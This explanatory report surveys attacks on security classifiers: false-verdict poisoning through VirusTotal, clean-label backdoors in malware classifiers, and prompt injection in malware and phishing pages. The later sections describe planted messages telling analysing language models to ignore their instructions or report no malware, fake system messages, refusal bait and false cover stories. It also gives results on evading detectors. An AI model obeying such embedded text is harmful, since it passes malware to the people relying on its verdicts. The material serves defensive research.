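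A small test from 2025 suggests that some products still depend heavily on VirusTotal. Eddy Willems, a security specialist, described the test to Acohido in *Is your antivirus catching fresh threats — or just echoing VirusTotal?*. Willems changed single bytes in real malware until the antivirus product Ultra AV no longer recognised it, then uploaded five of the altered files to VirusTotal. Ultra AV flagged three of them by the fourth day and the other two on the fifth. It never flagged the altered files he had not uploaded.

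The files that weren't uploaded make this a better-controlled test than Dr.Web's. But Ultra AV's makers may have received the five files through VirusTotal and analysed them properly, so the test doesn't prove they copied verdicts. The detections were also correct, and the company called its approach "a positive for consumers". Depending on a shared verdict would be harmful if that verdict were wrong.

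### Doctored copies of real software

The files in Kaspersky's 2010 test were useless, so blocking them harmed no customers. But from about 2009 to 2013, antivirus firms received altered copies of software that people used.

In March 2013, many customers called Microsoft to complain that its antivirus program had quarantined code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that it took about six hours to find the cause. Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate printer file, and Microsoft had classified that copy as malicious. The original looked so similar that the program quarantined it too. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of other good files that someone had altered to look bad.

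Three other firms reported similar attacks. Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. AVG's former technology chief said that waves of bad samples usually came four times a year for about four years, with the last in early 2013. Kaspersky said that an unknown party tricked it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam.

These accounts come from competing companies, so there is little doubt that the attacks happened, but the amount of damage is much less certain. Antivirus products make false detections for many reasons, and security executives told Reuters that firms often catch these errors after only a few customers have had problems.

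### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly carried out such attacks for more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013. They said its researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' products to find ways to cause false detections, and anonymously sent doctored files to VirusTotal. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish firms that copied the company's work.

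Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that it and other leading antivirus firms had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and that nobody yet knew who was responsible.

Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Batchelder declined to comment on any role Kaspersky might have played. Avast's chief operating officer had earlier suspected malware writers who wanted some fun. SecurityWeek quoted a Symantec manager as saying that Symantec had investigated and had suspects, but Kaspersky was not among them. John Hawes of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin had regularly seen false alarms spread between products, but he doubted that a vendor would cause them deliberately because the benefits would be small.

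The public evidence against Kaspersky consists of the two former employees' testimony. The 2010 experiment shows that the company understood the weakness, but Kaspersky publicised it, so others could learn of it too.

### Checking detections against clean software

A firm can catch many of these errors by scanning a collection of known harmless files before it releases an update. Hawes told SecurityWeek that any major vendor should do this routinely. Like Gmail's golden set, however, the collection is incomplete. Sharov said that Dr.Web still produced false positives because it could not "gather all the clean files in the world". The collection will almost certainly include Windows components, but it may lack a driver for an unusual printer.

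As another safeguard, VirusTotal asked large software makers in 2015 for information about their programs. It marked those files when it passed them to antivirus firms, so that the firms could ignore false detections. This evidence comes from the software makers rather than from a count of verdicts.

Independent testers also measure false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) accompanies a malware detection test and lists harmless files that products flagged. Such a test makes copying less attractive, since a copied error can lower a product's score if the testers know the file is clean.

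### Ransomware files that would not run

Attackers can also corrupt shared labels with variants of real malware. The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which includes a case called VirusTotal poisoning. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, McAfee's threat researchers discovered it when they noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many samples had arrived on VirusTotal within a short time.

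The samples contained the same text, shared between 74% and 98% of their code and had the same compile time, according to Hack Liberty's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of MITRE's entry. Someone had turned one original file into many variants with a program that rewrites code. Several antivirus firms classified the variants as ransomware, although most would not run.

MITRE's entry describes this as poisoning the data that classifiers use to recognise the family. The case is good evidence that the files entered the shared collection and received labels, but the entry doesn't report how much any classifier's accuracy changed. The flood showed up in the number of reports for a single family, much as emails with invisible characters showed up in Microsoft's count. An analyst who relied on that number to track ransomware would have seen an apparent outbreak, even though most of the files were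 harmless.

### Turning false verdicts into a poisoned classifier

In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues tested whether an attacker could produce false labels for Android apps. They took small files that antivirus engines already recognised as malware and put them into harmless apps, in a place where the files did nothing. They then uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal. Each app was flagged by at least one engine, and by an average of 13 of the 62. When the researchers repackaged 20,284 apps without adding malware, no engine flagged any of them.

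This could happen without firms copying one another, because each engine could independently detect the same inserted file. But a classifier that did not analyse that part of the app would receive only the features of a harmless program, labelled as malware.

The researchers then simulated how such labels affect classifiers trained on them. They added five variants of the TikTok app, labelled as malware, to a training set of about 32,000 apps. The table shows the results at thresholds that allowed the classifiers to flag 1% or 0.1% of harmless apps. The detection rates are for the 1% threshold.

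| Classifier | Malware detected before attack | Malware detected after attack | Runs that flagged TikTok, 1% threshold | Runs that flagged TikTok, 0.1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.5% | 92.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision trees | 96.6% | 96.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 90.4% | 89.9% | 80% | 60% |

The detection rates changed by at most half a percentage point, which is within the normal variation between runs. The stricter threshold protected two of the classifiers from five variants, but with 50 variants, the decision trees flagged TikTok in half the runs.

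Lan and colleagues also tested a defence that compares each training app's label with those of the most similar apps and removes the app if they disagree. With 100 variants in the training data and the 1% threshold, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs. The variants resembled one another so closely that their false labels appeared to confirm each other.

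## Backdoors planted in malware classifiers through correctly labelled files

In the TikTok experiment, antivirus engines mislabelled harmless apps. An attacker can also poison a malware classifier with harmless files that the engines label correctly. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports laboratory attacks of this kind using Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. The poisoned classifiers let through much of the malware that carried a pattern chosen by the attacker, while their accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

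### How harmless files teach a backdoor

Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good classifier. Harmless software is especially varied, so many companies rely on shared feeds such as VirusTotal to cover it. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, in this case a combination of values for some of the features that the classifier uses.
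2. The attacker gives a set of harmless programs these values and uploads them.
3. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs harmless, and companies train on them.
4. The attacker gives malware the same values and releases it.

In the training data, most or all files with the trigger are harmless, so the learning algorithm treats the trigger as evidence that a file is harmless. The attacker wants a backdoored classifier F_b that agrees with the clean classifier F on every ordinary file x, but passes a malicious file m once it carries the trigger t:

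F_b(x) = F(x) and F_b(m + t) = harmless

Some features affect a classifier's verdicts much more than others. To find them, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method that explains a model's score for a file by dividing it among the features:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is a starting value and each other term is one feature's contribution. Positive contributions push the verdict towards malicious and negative ones towards harmless. Adding up each feature's contributions over many files shows which features matter most.

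The researchers built two kinds of trigger from this information. For an *artificial* trigger, they chose the value of each feature separately. After three or four features, no ordinary file had the same combination, so the classifier learned how to label it mostly from the poisoned files. For a *blended* trigger, they chose values that already occurred together in hundreds or thousands of harmless files, which makes the poisoned files harder to spot.

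### Two accuracies for the same classifier

The main experiment used 600,000 Windows programs from the EMBER data set for training, half of them malicious. The table shows how an artificial trigger affected two classifiers, a set of decision trees and a neural network. Accuracy on malware with the trigger starts at 100% because the researchers counted only malware that the clean classifier had caught.

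| Poisoned share of training files | Decision trees: clean files | Decision trees: malware with trigger | Neural network: clean files | Neural network: malware with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 99.1% | 13.2% |
| 1% | 98.6% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 20.4% |
| 2% | 98.6% | 0.04% | 99.1% | 28.3% |

Poisoning 1% of the training files gave the attack a 97.2% success rate against the decision trees but left accuracy on clean files unchanged to one decimal place. The false positive rate rose only from 1.12% to 1.16%. Ordinary test files almost never carry the trigger, so testing on them would not reveal the backdoor.

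More poison strengthened the attack on the decision trees but weakened the one on the neural network. The number of features in the trigger mattered more for the network. The network's figures in the table are for a trigger of 32 features, while the trigger for the decision trees used eight. With 128 features and 1% poison, the network caught only 1.7% of the malware.

### Triggers in working programs

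In those tests, the attacker could change any of the 2,351 features. In real programs, many features depend on one another or are hard to set to a chosen value. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could change 17 features of a Windows program. With 1% poison and an artificial trigger limited to these features, the decision trees missed 44% of the malware, instead of 97%. With a blended trigger, they missed only 17%.

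The tool could add the trigger for the decision trees to 75 of 100 randomly chosen harmless programs, all of which still behaved harmlessly in an isolated test environment. It added the trigger and preserved the malicious behaviour in only 47 of 100 malicious programs. Two commercial antivirus scanners didn't change their verdict on any of the harmless programs. An attacker could therefore expect the harmless files to be labelled correctly but would have to discard about half of the malware.

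The method also worked on PDF files and Android apps. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a PDF classifier caught 21% of malicious documents that contained the trigger. With 2% poisoned, an Android classifier caught 43% of malicious apps that contained the trigger, and its accuracy on clean apps fell by no more than 0.03 percentage points.

### A backdoor for one malware family

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that malware authors want to protect only their own programs, and that a backdoor limited to those programs might be harder to find than one that lets through anyone's malware. They designed a trigger that works only in combination with features that one malware family already has. The classifier should still flag another author's malware if it carries the same trigger.

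They tested this on 149,534 Android apps, using about two thirds for training. They poisoned about 100 harmless apps, or 0.1% of the training set. The table shows four of the ten families they tried. Without poisoning, the classifier's F1 score was 0.926.

| Protected family | Apps in family | Family's malware that got through with trigger | Other malware that got through with trigger | F1 on clean apps |
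|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% | 0.927 |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% | 0.927 |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% | 0.925 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% | 0.923 |

The backdoor was most selective for Leadbolt. If a defender discovered Leadbolt's trigger and tested it on other malware, less than a tenth would get through, so the trigger might not look like much of a threat. The backdoor for Cussul let through most other malware, probably because Cussul's features are common in other families.

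This selectivity defeats tests that search for triggers. One such test, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small change that makes a classifier give every input the same label, but a selective backdoor may have no such change. Another, MNTD, trains thousands of clean and backdoored classifiers and learns to tell them apart by their outputs on a set of inputs. Given a random clean classifier and a random one with one of Severi and colleagues' blended triggers, MNTD rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 92% of the time. For the selective backdoors, it did so at most 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

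These results cover only particular tests. A mathematical proof shows that some other backdoors can escape every efficient test. A defender could search for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but Yang and colleagues point out that attackers could respond by splitting their malware into smaller groups, each with its own trigger.

Giving the defender older samples of the attacker's malware did not help much. In tests on three families, the classifier trained on about two thirds of each family's apps, correctly labelled as malicious, but still let through at least 88% of the family's malware once it carried the trigger. Triggers built from working code taken from harmless apps got between 79% and 93% of the same three families' malware past the classifier.

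### Harmless files that look malicious

A backdoor's strength also depends on which harmless files carry the trigger. A classifier can learn little from a file that it already considers harmless. If it gives such a file a 2% probability of being malicious, the usual penalty for classifiers that output probabilities is −ln(0.98), or 0.02. Training tries to minimise the sum of these penalties. If the classifier instead gives a harmless file an 85% probability of being malicious, the penalty is −ln(0.15), or 1.9, about 94 times as large. If many such files share a trigger, the classifier can easily reduce their penalties by learning to associate the trigger with harmlessness.

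In earlier laboratory attacks, researchers searched for harmless files that happened to resemble malware. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead created such files by adding non-functional bytes to harmless Windows programs and adjusting the bytes until a detector gave the programs high maliciousness scores. They then added the trigger and used the files to poison the detector's next update.

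The researchers tested the method on MalConv, one of the neural networks in *EXE-Bench*. With 1% of the training set poisoned (320 of 32,000 files), the trigger alone gave an attack success rate of 5.5%. With the altered files, the rate rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Clean accuracy was 98.8% in both cases. Against a newer version of the network, the success rate rose only from 9.6% to 13.7%, which is within the variation between runs. But with a stronger trigger from earlier work, it rose from 65% to nearly 100%.

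The files' labels remained correct. Xin and colleagues inserted the bytes in two ways and sent VirusTotal 100 poisoned programs made with each. Five or more engines flagged only 1% of each group, even though the target detector had given the files an average score of 0.85. When the researchers used content from real malware instead, at least five engines flagged 97% of the files, which would have ruined the attack.

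The disagreement between the detector and the engines could serve as a warning. Suppose a detector normally flags 1% of the 16,000 harmless files in a training set as malicious, or 160 files. If it also flags all 320 poisoned files, the count triples to 480. An operator could see this increase by running the old detector on the new training data, but not by measuring clean accuracy after training. The researchers did not test this check, and it would be less useful if new kinds of harmless software often caused similar disagreements.

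### Cleaning the training data

Several defences try to remove poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tested three on the Windows data, with 6,000 of the 600,000 training files poisoned. Isolation Forest, which looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when they carried an artificial trigger. When used to protect the decision trees, it also removed about 11,500 other harmless files, nearly 4% of the harmless total. Trees trained on the remaining files caught 99% of malware with the trigger.

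The same method found only 204 of the 6,000 files with a blended trigger. A second defence grouped similar files and removed suspicious ones. Across all the tests, it discarded between about a third and nearly half of the harmless files but never removed all the poisoned files. In one test, the neural network caught 41% of malware with the trigger before this cleaning and 35% after it.

At first, attackers seemed to face a choice between a strong trigger that was easy to find and a weaker one that was hard to find. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found that this trade-off is less strict if the attacker poisons harmless files that resemble malware. The table shows their results with 1% poison on part of the 2018 EMBER data. The success rates are for classifiers trained on uncleaned data, and the last column shows how many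 poisoned files Isolation Forest would have removed.

| Values used in the trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Poisoned files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Fairly high values for each feature | 97.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% |

The blended trigger from 2020, in the last row, had a success rate of only 46.9% with randomly chosen harmless files. On newer Windows programs, choosing files that resembled malware raised the success rate from 7.2% to 72.3%, and Isolation Forest found only 2.6% of the poisoned files. Each figure is an average of three runs that sometimes differed a lot, so small differences between triggers mean little.

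Clean accuracy was again uninformative about the attack's success. In the 2018 data, attack success ranged from 6% to 99% across all the triggers and both ways of choosing files, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%.

Some other defences require a set of files that experts have verified as clean, which is expensive. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested one such defence on a neural network that detects infected computers from their network traffic, in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, the defence reduced the attack's success rate only from about 65% to 30%.

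They therefore designed a method that needs no clean set. It takes the files labelled harmless, groups them by their most important features, and assumes that the largest group is clean. It trains a model on that group and the malware, adds the groups that the model fits best, and repeats this until it has added 80% of the groups. The remaining groups are the most likely to contain poisoned files.

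On a sample of 60,000 Windows programs, leaving those groups out cut attack success from 98.7% to 6.2% with 4% poison. The drawback was a false positive rate of about 2.05%. The researchers also tried keeping the suspicious files but replacing their most important features with values from files they considered clean. This gave a false positive rate of about 1.65%, or 4,000 fewer false alarms per million harmless files, but it did not stop the attack. With 2% poison, attack success rose from 59% to 68%.

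An attacker who knew about this defence could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger to make the poisoned files less likely to form a group. This would probably also weaken the backdoor.

Xin and colleagues tested a defence that looks for poisoned files among those the model learns most easily. They had designed their poisoned files to be hard to learn, and the defence found none of the 320 used against MalConv. It also reduced MalConv's clean accuracy from 99% to 56%. On the newer network, the defence found eight poisoned files and reduced attack success to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 50%. Half the test files were malicious, so flagging every file would have been just as accurate.

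### Whether a drift detector gives the missing alarm

Antivirus operators can use a drift detector to find files that differ from the training data. Malware with a trigger might differ enough for the detector to flag it, which could reveal a backdoor that accuracy tests on files without the trigger miss.

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector called Transcendent, which compares a new file with the training files of each class. If the classifier calls a file harmless, and 32% of the harmless training files fit that class no better than the new file does, the file's *credibility* is 0.32. If only 8% of the malicious training files fit the malicious class no better than the new file does, its *confidence* is 1 − 0.08, or 0.92. Low credibility suggests that the file is unlike anything the classifier has learned, so the operator can set it aside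 for an analyst.

CADE, a detector by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), uses a neural network to reduce each file's features to a short list of numbers. Training places files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. CADE then measures how far a new file is from the centre of each class, compared with the usual distance for that class, and treats the file as drifting if it is far from every centre.

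Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked both detectors together with a malware classifier. In their simulation, an analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection, which was 8% of the 6,212 new Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 new Android apps. The attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector does not rank it among those 500.

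The researchers first altered malware without poisoning the training data. Larger changes fooled the Windows classifier more often, raising the success rate from 78% to 100%. But when CADE was also in use, larger changes could lower the overall success rate, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data.

Transcendent reacted differently from CADE, even when both used the same kind of neural network. It measured how far a file was from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so a file far inside the harmless side counted as typical even if it was far from any real harmless file. Large changes designed to fool the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

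Against the Windows classifier alone, 100 poisoned files gave the attack a success rate of 87% to 100%, depending on the trigger's design. Adding more poisoned files made little difference or helped the attack slightly. With a drift detector in place, adding more sometimes lowered the attack's overall success.

Yang, Lie and Papernot trace this to CADE's neural network, which must also reconstruct each file's features from its short list of numbers. If there are many different poisoned files, the network may not have room for all of them near the centre of the harmless class. It then places files with the trigger further away, where they look more unusual. In one test on Windows files, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 files doubled the average distance of malware with the trigger from the harmless centre. With a larger network, the distance fell slightly instead. An operator can't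 rely on this effect as a defence, because it depends on the size of the network and the attacker's choices.

A drift detector used this way also gives no obvious alarm, because the analyst receives 500 files whether or not there is an attack. The useful warning would be that the classifier had passed an unusual number of malicious files among those 500, especially if they had a pattern in common. An analyst who only corrects each label could easily miss the pattern.

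The detector can even make poisoned files more likely to enter the training data. In the simulation, the operator retrains the classifier on the most unusual files, since they should be the most informative about new software. An attacker can therefore make harmless files more likely to be selected by making them look unusual. The analyst will correctly label them harmless, which the attack requires.

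### How close the experiments are to a vendor's system

The biggest practical difference is the number of poisoned files. If a vendor trains on 100 million files, 1% is a million files, and the 0.1% used for the selective backdoors is 100,000. An attacker would need far fewer if the vendor updated an existing classifier with a smaller batch of recent files, as in the RAMP experiment, but would still have to get them into the batch without knowing how the vendor chooses it.

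The attackers in these experiments also had information that vendors try to keep secret. Severi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew which features the classifier used, and Xin and colleagues let the attacker see the detector's exact scores. Skylight Cyber obtained both kinds of information from Cylance's product, so the assumptions are plausible for at least some products. The attack was weaker when the attacker had only a fifth of the training data, a different model and the 17 changeable features. Under those conditions, a blended trigger lowered detection by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and about 40 points with 4% poison.

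The 2026 results from the comparison of triggers and the drift detector study are further from practice because the researchers changed lists of feature values and did not build working programs. The drift detector study also assumed that every new file added to the training data came from the attacker, which would make poisoning much easier than in a real feed, but its attacker knew only 10% of the original training data.

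The experiments mostly tested a single static classifier, and the other layers of a commercial product might stop the malware. None of these studies reports a backdoor in a commercial antivirus product. That is only weak evidence that no one has planted one, because a successful backdoor would leave the vendor's usual accuracy figures almost unchanged.

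## Malware and phishing pages that address the language model reading them

A backdoor works only if the attacker gets files into a training set. Since 2025, some malware authors have tried an easier method, putting a message in the malware for the language model that will analyse it. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a language model will read, in the hope that the model will obey it as an instruction. It is a form of evasion, so it can work the first time a model reads the file.

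### How a file's text reaches the model

Most programs are too long for a language model to read in full. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which ordinary software first extracts evidence from the file, such as readable text, the product name and version, and the system functions the program uses. The model receives this evidence with a question from the operator and returns a verdict, a confidence score and a written explanation. VirusTotal and Microsoft's Defender both offer AI analysis of suspicious files.

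Unlike a classifier that scores features, a language model receives the operator's question and the file's contents as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the file begins and train the model to ignore instructions after that point, but the model may still mistake text in the file for the operator's instructions. ESET considers this an architectural weakness of current models, which have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

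The message doesn't have to affect what the malware does. Computers ignore comments in a script, for example, but a model reads them like any other text.

### Messages found in real malware

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) was the first public account of malware containing a message to the language model analyzing it. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. In the program, its author asked the model to ignore its previous instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis as normal. The program looked unfinished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

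*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from Cisco Talos, traces the method to FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a comment at the top telling AI systems that the script only did some harmless mathematics. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is better evidence that attackers expect AI analysis than that the comment works.

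Later messages had other aims. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) described a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. The program contained 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks, lack of memory and other failures. Their format imitated the markers that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from the file. SentinelLABS believes the messages were meant to make a model refuse, abandon or cut short the analysis. It attributes the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

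ESET found a simpler attempt to provoke a refusal, which it named GuardBreaker and disclosed in August 2026. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine, and the script included a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. Developers train models to decline such requests, and a model that declined this one might never examine the malicious code further down.

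ESET also describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. The author apparently hoped to fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

SentinelLABS and ESET explain what the attackers probably intended, but neither reports testing whether it worked. Such malware may also be rare. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 12 samples from its collection of AI-linked malware had appeared on computers running the company's protection software. Those 12 included ransomware probably written with AI's help, so probably fewer than 12 contained messages for an AI analyst.

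### What a 35% success rate means

Talos studied 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. In the Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed*, Cadieux (2026) gives 35% as the rate for these techniques in general, but Fetterman reports it only for the best ones, so the average was probably lower.

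The 84 samples don't show how common the method is, because Talos searched specifically for malware containing this kind of language. The search could also have missed messages in an unfamiliar form. Some of the more advanced samples contained text tailored to particular models, so their success could depend heavily on which model analyzes them.

How much repeated analysis helps depends on whether the 35% comes from variation between runs or between models. Suppose an operator analyses each file three times and investigates it if any run calls it malicious. If each run independently has a 35% chance of going wrong, all three will go wrong only about 4% of the time. But if a message always works on some models and never on others, running the same model three times won't help. ESET recommends checking results with more than one model, which would help in either case unless the same message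 fools them all.

### Tests on phishing detectors

Phishing pages give attackers even more places to hide a message, because a detector may read the page's source code, its web address and a picture of it. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They then made 2,000 variants by inserting each of 25 messages at each of eight places in every page. Without the messages, all four models they tested recognised every page as phishing.

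The researchers first used a minimal prompt that only asked whether the page was phishing, and then a detailed prompt with instructions for checking the page's address, appearance and code. They also tested their own defence, InjectDefuser. It marks the page's contents as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions there, gives the model a list of the brand's real web domains, and checks that the model's answer has the right format.

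The first three columns of figures in the table show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last two show the share of 250 legitimate but little-known websites that each model wrongly flagged.

| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False positives, minimal prompt | False positives, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
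| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

InjectDefuser worked best with GPT-5, the strongest of the four models. With Gemma, it flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites as phishing, so some of its apparent resistance to attack may come from flagging more pages overall. The detailed prompt made Grok more vulnerable, which suggests that longer instructions alone are not a reliable defence.

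The researchers also added messages to 25 real phishing pages, making 225 altered pages. With InjectDefuser, the attacks succeeded more often on these pages than on the imitation pages for GPT-5 (8.9%), about as often for Grok (25.8%), and less often for Llama (48.0%) and Gemma (20.4%). The two tests are not directly comparable, because the test on real pages used only three types of message, including the most effective type. The imitation pages also had random web addresses, which made them easier to recognise as phishing.

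With the minimal prompt, even messages placed only in the web address succeeded 20% to 33.5% of the time against three of the models, though never against Gemma.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower success rates for emails. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 correctly classified between 88% and 95% of unmodified emails in a set that was half phishing. The researchers then took 1,000 phishing emails and added an instruction to call every email safe. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude 1.3% and Grok 12.3%. Some of the misses may have been ordinary errors, because the researchers did not limit the test to emails that the models normally caught.

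A second experiment suggests that the added text can help the detector. The researchers reworded 189 phishing emails in more professional language. Claude missed 12.7% of the reworded emails, but only 2.9% when they also contained one of six injected messages. GPT-4o's miss rate fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, while Grok's rose from zero to 1.6%. Claude and GPT-4o may have treated the messages as signs of phishing.

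Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies, and their success rates could be quite different. Operators may still prefer smaller or older models to save time and money. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 averaged 14.65 seconds per page, which would make it very hard for a large provider to check every page or email.

### False explanations

In the study by Koide and colleagues, the most effective messages falsely claimed that the page had a legitimate purpose, such as research or security training. With the minimal prompt, these claims succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. A model can accept such a claim without disobeying its instructions, because it is supposed to consider the page's stated purpose.

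Choi and colleagues found a similar difference with malware. They added a cover story to 50 malicious Windows programs, presenting each as part of a legitimate security product. Such products monitor other programs and record activity, so the story was an innocent explanation for functions that would otherwise look suspicious. This didn't change how the programs ran.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro originally classified 35 of the 50 programs as malicious. After the researchers added the story, it classified 30 of those 35 as harmless. When they added direct instructions to the same programs instead, no verdicts changed to harmless. The story also worked on 16 of 40 Linux programs.

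The researchers then used a prompt that told the model to verify claims before accepting them. This halved the number of harmless verdicts, but the model still labelled 15 of the 35 malicious Windows programs harmless. The experiment used a fixed set of files and one kind of story, so the exact rates may not apply to other malware. But Gemini's resistance to direct instructions did not protect it from a plausible false story.

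### What the logs record

A false "harmless" verdict looks the same in a log as a correct one, so the operator needs an independent check to find it. A rise in the number of files that other detectors flag but the language model passes could be a warning, but the operator can see it only by comparing the verdicts file by file.

Refusals produce no verdict, so they don't lower a detection rate calculated only from completed analyses. Suppose a model receives 10,000 malicious files a day and normally detects 95% of them. Attackers then add a comment like GuardBreaker's to 400 of the files, and the model refuses to analyse them. It detects 9,120 of the other 9,600, so its detection rate among completed analyses is still 95%. If the pipeline lets through files without a verdict, the number of malicious files that get past it each day rises from 500 to 880.

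A separate count of failed analyses would make the attack obvious. If 50 files a day normally get no verdict, the attack would raise the count to 450. Some failures have innocent causes, such as damaged files or network problems, but the operator can investigate a sudden increase without knowing which files are malicious. ESET advises operators to check further when output is missing. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, another Talos newsletter, argues that defenders also need to be able to customise the safety rules that make models refuse.

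Incomplete reports are harder to notice. If a message makes a model stop after the first part of a file, the model may still return a valid verdict based on what it has read, and the log would then contain a harmless verdict and no error. An operator could catch some of these cases by recording how much of the extracted evidence the model processed and checking whether its report covers all of it. This check would help against messages like those in Gaslight, though SentinelLABS does not report testing it.

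Koide and colleagues saw cases where the model's explanation mentioned signs of phishing, but an injected message had caused it to answer in the wrong format. Software that expects a particular format can't use such an answer, so InjectDefuser repairs small formatting errors and treats larger ones as possible signs of manipulation.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how researchers count refusals and unusable answers. Koide and colleagues counted them all as successful attacks, while Hasan and colleagues excluded answers without a clear label. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 altered phishing pages, calls 10 harmless and gives no usable answer for the other 20. The attack success rate is 30% by the first method (30 of 100 pages) but 12.5% by the second (10 of 80 usable answers). This difference may account for part of the gap between the two studies' results.

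A log of verdicts can also leave out a loss of confidence. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the cover story often lowered the severity or confidence that GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 assigned to a file, even when the verdict stayed the same. The researchers therefore used two measures of success. The strict one counts only changes from malicious to harmless, while the softer one also counts changes to "suspicious" or "unknown". Neither counts a fall in confidence alone, though that can matter if analysts handle the most certain alerts first.

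### Searching for the inserted text

Fetterman argues that the inserted text is always detectable because it must always be readable. An attacker can encrypt the malicious code, but has to leave the message in a form that the model can read. Cadieux recommends treating instructions addressed to analysis systems as suspicious. A search for such instructions could run before the language model reads the file, so a message that fools the model would not affect the search.

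This is a good way to find copied messages like FRUITSHELL's, but many legitimate programs that use a language model also contain prompts. Suppose a search of a million files finds 20 malicious files with injected messages and 480 legitimate programs with prompts. Only 4% of the alarms would be correct. The operator could send all 500 files for closer analysis, but blocking them automatically would cause too many false positives. Most of the matches in Microsoft's first search for invisible characters in email were also harmless.

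The operator may also search a part of the file that does not contain the readable text. Koide and colleagues put some messages into images, which a model can read from a screenshot of the page even though the words are not in the page's source code. To find them, the operator would also need to extract text from the screenshot.

Cover stories are a more serious problem for Fetterman's argument. They are readable, but they contain no instructions and can look like ordinary product information, so a search for commands addressed to an AI would miss them. Choi and colleagues conclude that analysis systems must separate facts they have verified from claims made in the file. For example, if a program is labeled as coming from a well-known security company, the system can check whether it carries that company's valid digital signature.

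## False orders and the trading models that read them

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution, to mislead other traders. US prosecutors have documented tens of thousands of episodes. In laboratory tests, well-chosen orders worth tens of thousands of dollars changed the predictions of machine-learning models. There is much less evidence that real spoofers have changed such models' predictions, because court documents rarely explain how the victims made their decisions.

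### How a model reads an order book

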